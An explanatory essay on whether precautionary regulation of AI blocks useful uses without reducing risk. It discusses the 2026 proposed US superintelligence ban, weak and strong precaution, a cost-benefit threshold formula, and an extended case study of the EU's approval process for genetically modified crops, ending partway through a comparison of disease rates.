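# Can precautionary regulation of AI stall beneficial uses without lowering risk?

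## The claim, its premises and how to test it

Precautionary regulation restricts an activity, or requires approval for it, before anyone has established that the activity does harm. Drug licensing, for example, is a system of prior approval, in which a company must show a regulator its trial results before it sells a new drug. The broader idea, the precautionary principle, took shape in West German environmental policy in the 1970s and spread widely. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) cites versions of it in at least fourteen international documents. The European Union's treaty makes it the basis of EU environmental policy. European governments applied it to genetically modified crops, and critics see the same approach in the EU's AI Act.

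The dispute sharpened in the United States in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the ban would cover AI already in use, since by the sponsors' own account it has the forbidden traits. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), the campaigner Andrea Miotti wants governments to act at once "instead of waiting for another warning shot". In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants an AI agency and sees a case for a temporary pause, even one of several years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far.

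### The claim in its strongest form

The policy analyst Adam Thierer (2022) argues in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* that rules requiring proof of safety in advance deprive people of products they would otherwise have had, and of the knowledge that comes from use. Engineers learn how a complex system fails largely by running it, so a ban on running it also prevents them from finding and fixing its faults. And since nobody can list the faults of a new technology beforehand, a precautionary rule may target harms that never appear and miss harms that nobody foresaw. In *Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), Thierer adds that American states would put competitiveness and national security at risk if they copied Europe's "regulate-first" model.

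The claim is that precautionary regulation stalls beneficial uses of AI without making the public safer, and perhaps leaves the public less safe than before. This is a more serious charge than the complaint that regulation is expensive, because expensive regulation can still be worthwhile.

Thierer makes an exception to the claim where harm is, for example, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic. He accepts the strictest controls in such cases, and he includes autonomous weapons among them. The dispute is over how much of the rest of AI belongs in this group.

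The claim breaks into three premises:

1. The rule stops or delays a use.
2. That use would have done more good than harm.
3. Total risk does not fall.

The critics need all three premises to be true, and each can fail while the others hold. A rule may block something useful but still reduce the danger. Or it may block nothing and leave the danger unchanged, so that it only adds paperwork.

Each premise also needs different evidence. A product may be missing from a regulated market because nobody there wanted to buy it, so showing that the rule kept it out requires a comparison with a similar market that has no such rule, or with the same market before the rule came in. Because the use did not happen in the regulated market, the best evidence on whether it would have done net good comes from places that went ahead with it. Total risk has to be measured worldwide, because a regulator who counts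 only domestic harm will record a success whenever a dangerous activity moves abroad.

If the claim is only about what *can* happen, one sound example is enough to establish it. Anyone using it against a particular rule must show that all three premises hold for that rule.

### Four ways a rule can leave risk where it was

The difference between hazard and risk matters here. A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a bottle of bleach under the sink or an AI model that can write attack code. Exposure is how far people or the environment come into contact with the hazard. A toddler who cannot open the cupboard has no exposure to the bleach. Risk is the chance and size of harm, and it depends on both hazard and exposure. In the household example, it is the chance that the child drinks the bleach and how badly it would injure them. Parents can lower that risk by buying a milder cleaner,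 which changes the hazard, or by fitting a latch, which changes the exposure. A rule that changes neither does not change the risk, even if it is costly to follow.

There are four ways for that to happen.

**There was no hazard.** The regulated thing was harmless all along, so the rule was a false alarm and could not lower risk. The regulator may still have acted reasonably. Sunstein offers a choice between a sure loss of $20 and a one percent chance of losing $1,980. The gamble loses slightly less on average, $19.80, yet most people take the sure loss, which is why they buy insurance. A family whose house never burns down has not wasted its premiums. A false alarm proves that the rule had a downside, but only the wider record of true and false alarms can show whether the regulator was too cautious.

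**Displacement** occurs when restricted work continues in another place or is done by someone else. The leakage rate measures displacement by dividing the increase in the activity elsewhere by the reduction where the restriction applies. For example, if a parking ban removes 100 cars from one street and 60 of them park on the next, the leakage rate is 60%, and the neighbourhood has 40 fewer parked cars.

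The measure comes from climate policy, where economists have worried for decades that a carbon price at home drives factories abroad. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations' climate science panel, collected simulations with leakage rates from about 10% to an extreme of 130%. A rate above 100% would mean the policy raised world emissions. The panel gave reasons to doubt such results: transport costs and local market conditions keep much production where it is, and governments tend to exempt the industries most likely to leave. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) pooled 25 modelling studies and found an average rate of 27%, with a range from −8% to 90%. A negative rate means emissions also fell abroad, which can happen when cleaner technology spreads. Leakage shrank as more countries took part, by nearly five percentage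 points for every extra ten percent of world emissions under the scheme.

These are mostly simulations. Studies of what firms did afterwards are less consistent, with some investment moving abroad and mixed findings on trade in goods. Carbon is also an imperfect guide to software, because a model file is much easier to move than a steelworks. Still, this literature gives little support to the assumption that all restricted work reappears elsewhere, since it usually finds only partial displacement.

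**The rule missed the hazard.** A rule aimed at one hazard may not reduce another, just as a school's peanut ban does nothing for a child with a milk allergy. Thierer says rules written before the evidence is in are prone to missing the real hazard because regulators have to guess where the harm will come from. But waiting for evidence also leaves harmful activities unregulated. Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, points to case studies in which governments acted too slowly, including on asbestos.

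**The substitute was as dangerous.** When people can't have one thing, they usually use another, and substitute risk is the risk of that alternative. A country that gives up nuclear power, for example, may burn more coal. Arsenic in drinking water is a clear example. Around 2001 the US government was considering cutting the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. The cut would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives annually or more than a hundred. Christine Todd Whitman, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency, said that natural arsenic reached 700 parts per billion or more in parts of the West and Midwest. The cost of cleaning the water there had already forced some water companies to close, and their customers dug wells and drank worse water.

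As Sunstein notes, some rules also reduce risks they were not designed to address, and a fair count of a rule's side effects has to include those reductions.

### Weak and strong precaution

People who argue over precaution often mean different things by it. The weak form appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when serious or irreversible damage threatens. Sunstein considers this close to a truism, useful mainly against industries that demand unambiguous proof of harm before anyone regulates them.

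In 1998 a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and set out a strong form of the principle. It dropped the limit to serious or irreversible damage, left out any mention of cost, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Few activities could meet the standard that Brent Blackwelder of Friends of the Earth described to a US Senate subcommittee in 2002, when he said the principle requires governments to prevent risky activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

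Versions between these extremes require a margin of safety or the best available technology. European courts have also taken a middle position. Under their approach, a state may impose restrictions when studies are inconclusive but real harm to public health remains likely if the risk materialises, provided the measures are objective and do not discriminate. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this approach to AI. Some AI proposals are much closer to the strong end. Reason criticised a Hawaii bill that would have required developers to supply "affirmative proof of safety" and created an office to decide whether and when new AI tools could reach consumers.

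Sunstein objects that the strong form gives no guidance because it forbids every decision, including the decision to do nothing, since every course carries some risk to somebody. Long drug trials protect patients from unsafe drugs, but they also keep good drugs from patients who die waiting. Genetically modified food might do ecological damage, but refusing it might lead to deaths that cheaper or more nutritious food would have prevented. In both cases, the strong form would forbid approval and refusal alike. Sunstein argues that people fail to notice this because they consider only some of the risks. They feel losses from the status quo more keenly than forgone gains, and they tend to think of nature as benign.

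This argument is hard to answer logically, but it works best against a universal rule that nobody quite follows in practice. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the strong form as a way of shifting the burden of proof on safety, so that firms know they must research the risks of what they sell. A law can do that for one class of products without paralysing anybody, as drug licensing does. Sunstein concedes that everything depends on what those who carry the burden have to show. Firms often meet the demanding standard of showing that the benefits exceed the risks, but requiring them to show that no harm will occur amounts to a ban.

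Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, gives a different reply in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (2016), denying that precaution was ever a decision rule. He describes it as a way of handling incomplete knowledge by looking at more options, asking who framed the question, examining the claimed benefits as hard as the alleged risks, and applying all of this to doing nothing as well as to the new technology. The result may be a labelling requirement, monitoring, containment, a licence or a liability rule. He says precaution is "about steering innovation, not blocking it". When regulators hold one technology back, he adds, they make room for another, as restraint on nuclear power did for renewables.

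The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* makes a similar point with a thought experiment in which a regulator with modern knowledge has to decide whether to approve the first steam engine. The prospect of global warming might well have justified a refusal, but humanity would then not have escaped general scarcity. The OECD suggests that regulators consider how to proceed instead of whether to, using small pilots, periodic reviews, and a readiness to change the rules as evidence comes in.

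Stirling and Sunstein disagree less than their tone suggests. Neither thinks the strong form of precaution can work as a formula, and both want the risks of inaction considered. Stirling's reply is weakest on how precaution works in practice. Gathering "deeper and more relevant information" takes time, and a firm whose application sits in review for ten years is in effect banned. He accepts that governments sometimes apply precaution to a new option but not to business as usual, which he calls illegitimate and says could lead to worse outcomes for health and the environment. He sees this as a sound idea badly applied, but the critics' claim is about rules as governments apply them, so his distinction doesn't help much in testing it.

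### Two mistakes and a threshold

A regulator can err by blocking something harmless or by permitting something harmful. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about decisions on noisy evidence, describes the trade-off between these mistakes. A stricter standard lets fewer hazards through but blocks more harmless things. Only better evidence reduces both kinds of mistake. The best standard depends on how common hazards are among the things under review and on how serious each mistake is.

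When the evidence barely helps distinguish what is harmful from what is harmless, the decision depends almost entirely on the prior odds of harm and on how bad it would be to allow something harmful or restrict something harmless. Small differences in how people weigh these two mistakes then lead to large differences in the policy they prefer, so one group favours a ban and another favours no rule at all, though they have read the same studies. This seems to describe much of the argument about AI.

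The calculation must give finite weight to both missed hazards and lost benefits. Weak precaution allows this, since calling a measure "cost-effective" implies that someone has compared what it achieves with what it costs. A strong form that puts health or nature above every other consideration in effect gives a missed hazard infinite weight, so the faintest suspicion justifies a ban, whatever the benefits lost. The opposite doctrine, sometimes called the innovation principle, has an equally absolute version in which speculative harms may never hold back concrete benefits. The weak versions of both doctrines can be weighed against each other in the same calculation, but the absolute versions leave no room for trade-offs.

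The burden of a precaution also depends on the measure. A needless label is far less of a burden than a needless ban, so we can't judge whether precaution is justified without knowing which restriction is proposed.

A simple rule follows, offered here as an illustration. Let *p* be the probability that the suspected harm is real and *L* the loss if it is. Let *B* be the benefit that people lose if the alarm is false, and *e* the share of the loss that the rule removes worldwide, after displacement and substitute risk. If the harm is real, the world loses *L* without the rule and (1 − *e*)*L* with it, so the rule saves *eL*. If the harm is not real, the rule costs *B*. Restriction is worth it when

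*p* · *e* · *L* > (1 − *p*) · *B*

which rearranges to

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *eL*).

Suppose the possible loss is twenty times the benefit, so that *B* = 1 and *L* = 20. The middle column below gives the probability of harm above which a regulator should act. The formula favors regulation in one respect, because it counts the lost benefit only when the alarm is false. A ban may also remove the benefit when the harm is real. Counting the lost benefit in both cases changes the condition to *p* · *e* · *L* > *B*, which gives the last column.

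| Share of the loss the rule removes (*e*) | Act above this probability, if the lost benefit counts only for a false alarm | Act above this probability, if it counts either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | about 9% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 50% | never |
| 0 | never | never |

The bottom row shows the critics' claim. If a rule removes none of the danger, no probability of harm and no size of loss can justify it. The rows above it support the critics less, because they show that a rule can be worth having despite substantial leakage. Where harm rises in step with activity, as with carbon emissions, *L* can stand for the harm from the regulated region's own activity, and *e* is then one minus the leakage rate. At the 27% average leakage rate that Chen and colleagues found, the threshold in the middle column rises only from about 5% to about 6%. Even at 90%, the top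 of their range, it is 33%.

Other harms do not rise in proportion to activity. If one copy of a dangerous model in the wrong hands is enough to cause the harm, stopping nine developers out of ten may remove very little of the loss. How much restricting AI development reduces harm therefore depends heavily on *e*, which will differ from one hazard to the next.

### What the formula leaves out

Stirling would object to writing down *p* at all. He uses the word risk only when people know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under what he calls uncertainty, they know the outcomes but have no sound basis for the probabilities. Under ambiguity, they disagree about what counts as harm, and under ignorance, they have not thought of all the possible outcomes. The hole in the ozone layer was a case of ignorance because nobody had thought of the mechanism that caused it. A single figure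 for *p* hides these differences and gives whoever supplies it a good deal of power over the answer. The formula is still useful for showing which disagreements matter. Two people whose estimates of *p* differ by more than a factor of ten may still agree that *e* is close to zero.

Irreversible loss is another problem for the formula. It treats a loss of 20 as twenty losses of 1, which is reasonable for money but not for extinction, since nobody is left to collect the later gains. For this reason, Taleb (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would put the burden of proof on the proposer, but only where the potential harm is systemic and could end in total, irreversible ruin. Thierer, who generally opposes precautionary regulation, allows a similar exception, but the two disagree about what it covers. Taleb applies the principle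 to genetically modified organisms, while Thierer thinks that the vast majority of AI falls outside the exception.

The claim also leaves out learning, which can strengthen or weaken the case for delay. If better evidence is on its way, a short delay sacrifices little and preserves a choice that an irreversible release would remove. But some evidence comes only from use, and a regulator who forbids the use while waiting for that evidence will never get it. Pilots like those the OECD suggests are meant to provide this evidence with less exposure. They work when a small trial is both safe and informative, which is easier to arrange for a vehicle on a few streets than for a model that anyone can download.

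The formula also adds up gains and losses without regard to who receives them, though they seldom fall on the same people. The firm that sells a product takes much of the gain, while its neighbours or customers may bear the harm. A country that restricts an activity bears the losses from its own rule, while much of any added safety may go to people in other countries. Some losers are also easier to identify than others. Patients injured by a bad drug can be counted, but those who would have lived if a good drug had arrived two years earlier mostly never learn that the delay affected them.

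## How Europe's approval system held back genetically modified crops

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have changed in the laboratory, usually by inserting a gene from another species. Bt maize, for example, carries a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that makes the plant produce a protein that destroys gut cells in certain insects. Caterpillars that eat the plant die, so the farmer can spray less insecticide. Other GM crops tolerate a weedkiller, so the farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. According to the US National Academies' review *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), insect resistance and weedkiller tolerance were the only GM traits in wide use.

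Farmers worldwide planted a record 216 million hectares of GM crops in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. EU farmers planted about 70,000 hectares in 2024, roughly 0.03% of that area, all of it MON810, a Bt maize. The French food safety agency ANSES puts 69,411 of those hectares in Spain and 906 in Portugal. Although the EU has kept GM crops out of most of its fields, it allows imports of GM soya and maize, which Europe's farm animals eat in large amounts.

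### From the first directive to the moratorium

In April 1990, the European Community (now the EU) adopted Directive 90/220, which required prior approval for releasing any GM organism into the environment. The breeding technique triggered this requirement, regardless of the plant's traits. Smart, Blum and Wesseler (2015), in *EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops*, note that many prominent voices in the 1980s had urged Europe to regulate the new trait instead of the method.

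The European Community approved several crops in the 1990s, including MON810 in 1998. New approvals stopped after October 1998, although no law had suspended them. In June 1999 five governments said they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. The halt lasted until 2004, and by then the EU had rewritten its laws. Directive 2001/18 covers release into the environment, including cultivation, and Regulation 1829/2003 covers food and animal feed. An approval lasts ten years, after which the company must renew it.

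### One maize in the approval system

In July 2001, the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred applied in Spain for permission to sell maize 1507 for cultivation. The plant resists insects and tolerates the weedkiller glufosinate. The account below comes from a judgment of the EU's General Court (2013) in a case that Pioneer brought over the delay.

A company starts an application by giving one country's authority a dossier of safety data. Pioneer had to revise its dossier in 2002 because the law had changed. Spain's authority reported in August 2003 that it saw no scientific evidence of a risk to health or the environment. Other governments objected, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for an opinion. In January 2005, EFSA found no evidence of likely harm. The Commission asked EFSA twice more, and EFSA confirmed its view in 2006 and 2008.

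After a favourable opinion, the Commission drafts a decision, which needs a qualified majority of the member states' representatives. In February 2009, when that meant 255 of 345 weighted votes, maize 1507 got no qualified majority for or against. The Commission then had a duty to send the proposal to the Council, where ministers meet, "without delay". It still hadn't done so at the end of the year, when Pioneer formally demanded that it act.

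The law allowed 120 days for a decision, not counting time spent waiting for scientific advice. The Commission itself calculated that this period ended in March 2007. Pioneer sued in 2007 and again in 2010, and in September 2013 the court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. The Commission had argued that Pioneer couldn't sue over a preparatory step, but the judges replied that this would let the Commission "block the adoption of the final decision indefinitely".

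Some of the later delay had a scientific reason. In a parliamentary question, a member of the European Parliament (2013) quotes a 2011 EFSA opinion that the maize's pollen could endanger some highly sensitive butterflies and moths under certain growing conditions. In June 2012 the Commission asked Pioneer for a new monitoring plan and for measures to protect these insects. The member says Pioneer refused, but ARC2020, a European network on farming and rural policy, reports that the company said it would work on improving its application. The concern emerged ten years after Pioneer applied, and it required precautions around the fields, so it can't explain the years in which the Commission held three favourable opinions and sent nothing to ministers.

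The court ruling did not lead to an approval. In January 2014 the European Parliament (2014) voted 385 to 200 to oppose cultivation. According to Reuters' *EU nations vote against GM crops, but not enough to block them* (2017), most governments voted against maize 1507 and a second variety, Bt11, in March 2017, but they too fell short of a qualified majority. Pioneer still had no decision nearly sixteen years after it applied.

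### Why the votes deadlock

Since November 2014, a qualified majority has required 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Germany, France and Italy then had about 41% of the population, so those three and any fourth country could deadlock a vote by abstaining. If the first committee deadlocks, the Commission can take the proposal to an Appeal Committee, which votes under the same rule. If the Appeal Committee also deadlocks, the Commission may approve the crop on its own authority.

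Smart and colleagues collected governments' votes on 50 GM varieties from 2003 to 2015. Governments reached a qualified majority in one of 61 ballots at the first committee, and in none of the 57 ballots at the Council or the Appeal Committee. At this upper level, Austria and Croatia always voted against approval and the Netherlands always voted in favour. The strongest predictor of a vote was which country was voting, while the type of crop and its intended use made no apparent difference.

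This suggests that the votes did little to distinguish safer crops from riskier ones. But EFSA had already cleared every crop on the list, so there may have been little difference in risk between them. A government that objects to all GM crops, perhaps because of their effect on farming, would also vote the same way each time, and its votes would add no information about the hazard of a particular crop.

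### Why imports got through

The voting deadlock can't by itself explain why Europe grows so few GM crops, because imports face the same votes. By 2015 the EU had approved 61 GM crops for import and processing but, by Smart and colleagues' count, had one approved for cultivation. The United States had approved 115 for cultivation.

Corteva, a US seed company, applied in March 2023 to import a maize that tolerates several weedkillers, and the application followed the usual course. EFSA gave a favourable opinion in October 2025. The two committees deadlocked on 27 April and 2 June 2026, and the Commission approved the maize on 29 June. These dates come from the European Parliament's *Genetically modified maize DP202216 x NK603 x DAS-40278-9 and its sub-combinations* (2026), a resolution asking the Commission to repeal the approval. The process took a little over three years, most of it for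 scientific review and about nine weeks for the two votes and the final decision.

With imports, the Commission uses its power to decide after a deadlock. When it approved and renewed four import permits in December 2025, the European Commission (2025) said it had a legal obligation to decide because the governments had not. It had a legal obligation to decide on maize 1507 too, but delayed for years. The most likely explanation is that more people would have felt a delay to imports. Few people in Europe would have noticed the absence of maize 1507, because nobody there had ever grown it. But Europe's livestock farmers depend on imported protein, especially soya, and Smart and colleagues cite research showing that an interruption could reduce farm incomes and jobs. Exporting countries had also brought a trade case.

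The Commission's reluctance can be defended on democratic grounds. LSE's *How EU member states have tried and failed to reach agreement* (2017) argues that the Commission seriously threatens accountability when it authorises GM crops without the Council's support. Over its two previous terms, Parliament adopted 74 non-binding resolutions objecting to GM approvals. In its 2026 resolution, Parliament also complained that EU farmers are at a disadvantage because imports need not meet the same standards.

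### National bans

The Commission approved one other crop for cultivation after the moratorium. In March 2010, more than thirteen years after the first application, it cleared Amflora, a potato that the German company BASF had designed to supply starch for industry. Austria, Greece, Hungary, Luxembourg and Poland banned it, according to EUbusiness. In December 2013, after BASF had abandoned the potato, the General Court annulled the approval because the Commission had not submitted its revised drafts to the member-state committees.

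Until 2015, a government could ban an approved crop only by invoking a safeguard clause, which required scientific grounds. EFSA found that none of the bans it received had such grounds. A new directive then let governments prohibit cultivation for other reasons, such as land use or farm policy. Within months, seventeen countries and regions of two more had opted out.

Supporters of the change hoped that governments that could ban a crop at home would stop blocking it for everyone else. Smart and colleagues doubted this because countries voted so consistently, and the 2017 vote on maize 1507 supports them. Most governments voted no, although a Commission spokesman had pointed out in DW's *EU nations vote against GM crops* that farmers in the opted-out territories would not grow the crops even if the EU approved them.

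Companies had begun to give up on getting approval before the opt-out existed. In July 2013 the American company Monsanto, frustrated by the slow procedure, said it would withdraw all its European applications for genetically modified crops except the one for MON810 (Agence Europe, 2013). The short list of approvals therefore leaves out crops that companies stopped trying to sell.

### Gene editing and the 2026 regulation

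Older genetic modification usually adds a gene from another species. Gene editing can instead change a plant's own DNA at a chosen spot, sometimes in a way that could have happened by chance. Breeders have long used radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, and EU law exempts the resulting plants from GM approval. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover plants made with newer mutation techniques. A gene-edited plant therefore needed GM approval, while a plant that got the same mutation by chance from radiation did not, even though the two plants and any hazards from them might be the same.

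A Commission study concluded in 2021 that the law was unfit for these plants, partly because laboratories sometimes can't tell an edited plant from a naturally mutated one. The EU changed the law in June 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), also known as Regulation 2026/1388, splits the new plants into two categories. Category 1 plants escape the GM rules if their changes stay within these limits:

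- Each edit may replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides, the individual letters of DNA, or delete any number of them.
- A protein-coding sequence may contain no more than three such edits.
- Breeders may also insert longer stretches of DNA from plants that could cross with the crop, under conditions meant to exclude new combinations of genes.
- The plant may have at most 20 changes per single set of chromosomes. That allows 40 in maize, which has two sets, and 120 in bread wheat, which has six.

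For a product going on sale, EFSA has 30 working days to check these conditions, and the Commission has another 30 to prepare a decision. Category 2 plants, which have more complex edits, still need a risk assessment and authorisation, and member states may still ban their cultivation. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category, and seed bags must identify category 1 varieties, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026).

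The 2026 regulation leaves out most of what earlier applicants wanted to sell. Plants with genes from species they could not cross with remain under the old law. An edited plant can't qualify for category 1 if its breeder set out to make it tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide. Those two traits dominate GM farming elsewhere, so the regulation would not have helped maize 1507.

The European Commission says the new rules apply from 17 July 2028, ten years after the court ruling, and the old GM rules cover edited plants until then. In its *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, the Commission plans to adopt the detailed requirements for applicants only in early 2028.

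### What European farmers gave up

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) gives the most widely cited estimate of the benefits. It pooled 147 studies that compared GM with non-GM soya, maize and cotton, using data from farms or field trials. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Average difference from non-GM crops | Insect-resistant | Herbicide-tolerant | All |
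|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | +25% (18 to 31) | +9% (2 to 17) | +22% (16 to 27) |
| Pesticide quantity | −42% (−52 to −31) | +2% (−20 to 25) | −37% (−48 to −26) |
| Farmer's profit | +69% (46 to 91) | +64% (−25 to 153) | +68% (46 to 90) |

The averages are a poor guide to Europe. Genetically modified crops have no higher yield potential than ordinary ones. They raise yields by reducing losses to pests and weeds, so farmers who already control pests well have less to gain. Klümper and Qaim found that yield gains were 14 percentage points higher in developing countries than in developed ones, and profit gains were about 60 points higher.

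Adding up the coefficients in Klümper and Qaim's regression gives a rough estimate of the yield gain from an insect-resistant crop in a developed country. For studies using farm surveys and simple comparisons, the gain is about 18% in journal articles but about 6% in other publications. Klümper and Qaim say the other publications include campaigners' reports, not all of which meet scientific standards. They found no significant effect of industry funding on the results. But they could not give more weight to the more precise studies, as meta-analyses usually do, because many studies did not report how precise they were.

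The farm surveys may also overstate the benefit of GM seed because, as the National Academies point out, farmers who buy it may be better farmers in other ways.

The National Academies committee examined US government data on maize, soya and cotton yields before, during and after the switch to GM varieties. It found no significant change in the rate at which yields were rising, although it accepted that the traits had contributed to yields in experiments.

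Both findings can be right. If a trait raises yields by 10% and farmers adopt it over fifteen years, it adds only about 0.6 percentage points to annual yield growth in that period and nothing afterward. That is easy to miss when one bad summer can cut the national maize yield by more than 10%. A trait that replaces spraying may also save farmers money without raising yields. So the national data can't rule out a useful gain, but they are evidence against the idea that Europe missed an agricultural revolution.

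Heinemann and colleagues (2014), in *Sustainability and innovation in staple crop production in the US Midwest*, compared crop yields in North America and Western Europe. They found that American yields were not exceptional and that Western Europe had kept up. Western Europe is a useful comparison because it had adopted almost no GM crops, but it also differs from North America in climate, subsidies and crop types. European farmers mostly sow winter rapeseed, for instance, which yields more than the spring rapeseed common in Canada. The study therefore shows that yields can grow well without GM crops, but not how much Europe would have harvested with them.

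The direct financial losses look modest. Purnhagen and Wesseler, in *Precaution and the Precautionary Principle*, cite estimates that Europe loses more than €200 million a year on GM maize and more than €170 million on GM sugar beet. Together that is about one euro a year for each EU resident. The total excludes crops that nobody developed because they had no European market, and there is no good way to value those.

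Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim (2022), in *Genetically modified crops support climate change mitigation*, estimated a larger environmental loss. They calculated that if Europe had adopted existing GM varieties of five crops as widely as the United States had, emissions would fall by 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, equal to 7.5% of the EU's agricultural emissions. Higher European harvests would reduce the need for farmers elsewhere to clear land. Most of the estimated saving depends on the size of the yield gains and on how much forest or grassland each extra tonne of European grain would spare. If the true yield gain in Europe is a third of the assumed one, most of the saving disappears.

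### Golden Rice and the value of waiting

The most serious loss described in this literature comes from the delay of Golden Rice, a crop for Asia whose grain is genetically modified to produce beta-carotene. The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A, and a lack of that vitamin blinds and kills children. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, modelled India's failure to approve the crop. They inferred from the delay that the authorities must have feared a cost of at least $199 million a year. They also estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay. Purnhagen and Wesseler put the forgone benefit at more than $700 million over ten years.

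These figures assume that the rice was ready for farmers at the start of that decade. The losses also shouldn't be attributed to the EU, since Asian governments decide what their farmers may plant. European opposition may have influenced those governments, but an estimate of what India lost doesn't measure how much of the delay Europe caused.

Wesseler's work also offers a way to judge when delay makes sense. Suppose introducing a crop has an irreversible cost *K* and brings a known gain *G* this year. Next year the authorities will learn whether the crop is good, which has probability *q*, or bad, in which case it is worth *X*. Let *β* be the value today of one euro next year. Waiting is then better than approving now if

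*X* < [*K*(1 − *qβ*) − *G*] / [(1 − *q*)*β*].

Suppose the cost is 100, the gain is 110, the chance that the crop is good is 80%, and *β* = 0.95. Waiting is then better only if a bad crop would do harm worth more than about 453, or four and a half times the cost of introducing it. The size of a good crop's later benefits doesn't affect this threshold, because the authorities can still approve the crop next year. Purnhagen and Wesseler say that, on present knowledge, the irreversible harm from GM maize and sugar beet is far below the level that would justify postponement.

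The model assumes that decision-makers who wait will act on what they learn, but Europe's system mostly did not work that way. Three favourable opinions on maize 1507 failed to produce a decision, and governments voted much the same way whatever the crop. Waiting under those conditions does as much harm as any other delay and provides little of the benefit that could justify it.

Wesseler and Qaim contributed to most of these estimates, so the estimates are not independent of one another. Both economists also broadly favour genetically modified crops.

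### Law or refusal?

Some of this loss would have happened without any law. Two British supermarket chains sold clearly labelled purée from GM tomatoes from 1996. It sold well at first, but public opinion turned and the shops dropped it in 1999, although no regulator had banned it. Scientific American's *EU Prepares New Draft GMO Maize Cultivation Approval* described maize 1507 in 2013 as unlikely ever to spread widely in Europe, even with approval, and listed sceptical consumers among its opponents. Most GM traits have not reached the market in the United States either, for reasons the National Academies describe as scientific, economic, social and regulatory.

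Farmers seem to have been more willing than shoppers to accept GM crops. In *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a report on Spain for the US Department of Agriculture, Guerrero (2025) describes the country as the EU's largest grower of GM maize and a major user of GM feed. In the department's report of the same title on Romania, Dobrescu (2025) says that most farmers there see biotechnology as a way to manage the risks of farming. Romanian farmers grew herbicide-tolerant soya until 2007, when their country joined the EU and had to apply rules that stopped them. But legal permission doesn't guarantee that farmers will want a crop. Portugal allows MON810, and its farmers planted fewer than a thousand hectares in 2024.

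No study found a clean way to separate the effects of the approval system from those of public opposition. Governments voted against GM crops partly because their voters disliked them, and years of official hesitation probably reinforced that dislike. The main obstacle probably differed between food and feed. EU law requires a label on GM food but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed, and shoppers who would refuse a GM tomato have bought those products for decades. A European farmer growing GM maize for pigs would therefore not have needed to win over shoppers, so the approval system and the national bans were probably the main obstacle. A GM potato or loaf of bread might have sold poorly even if it had been fully approved.

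## Whether the European crop rules made anyone safer

American farmers began planting GM soya and maize commercially in 1996, and North Americans have eaten food from these crops ever since. People in Britain and western Europe have eaten far less of it. If the food causes a disease, that disease should have become more common in North America than in Europe after the mid-1990s. Researchers call this a natural experiment because circumstances created the groups they compare.

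### Disease on both sides of the Atlantic

The National Academies review committee heard from people who blamed GM food for rising rates of cancer, allergies, autism and other conditions. It had no long-term studies comparing the diets of sick and healthy people, so it looked at disease statistics instead.

| Condition | Figures the committee used | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | New cases in the US and the UK; breast and cervical cancer in North America and western Europe | Similar patterns, with no obvious change after 1996 |
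| Coeliac disease | Diagnoses in one Minnesota county and in the UK | A rise in both, starting before 1996 |
| Food allergy | Reported allergies in US children; UK hospital admissions | A rise in both, at about the same rate |
| Autism | Diagnoses in the US and the UK | A steep rise in both from the early 1990s |
| Kidney disease | US surveys only | 12% of people in 1988–1994, 14% in 1999–2004, then no significant rise |
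| Obesity and type 2 diabetes | US figures only | Obesity rose until about 2009, but no faster after GM crops arrived; diabetes followed the same course |

The committee found no evidence that long-term patterns of disease differed between the two regions after GM food arrived.

Some of these comparisons are much better than others. The cancer records are good and go back to 1975 in the United States. For allergies, the committee had to compare surveys of American children with British hospital admissions, which count only severe reactions. Autism diagnoses depend heavily on how hard doctors look for it, and the committee couldn't say why the American rate was higher. Coeliac disease is a reaction to gluten in wheat, rye and barley, and no farmer grows GM versions of those cereals commercially, so GM food could only have contributed indirectly. There was no European comparison for kidney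 disease, obesity or diabetes.

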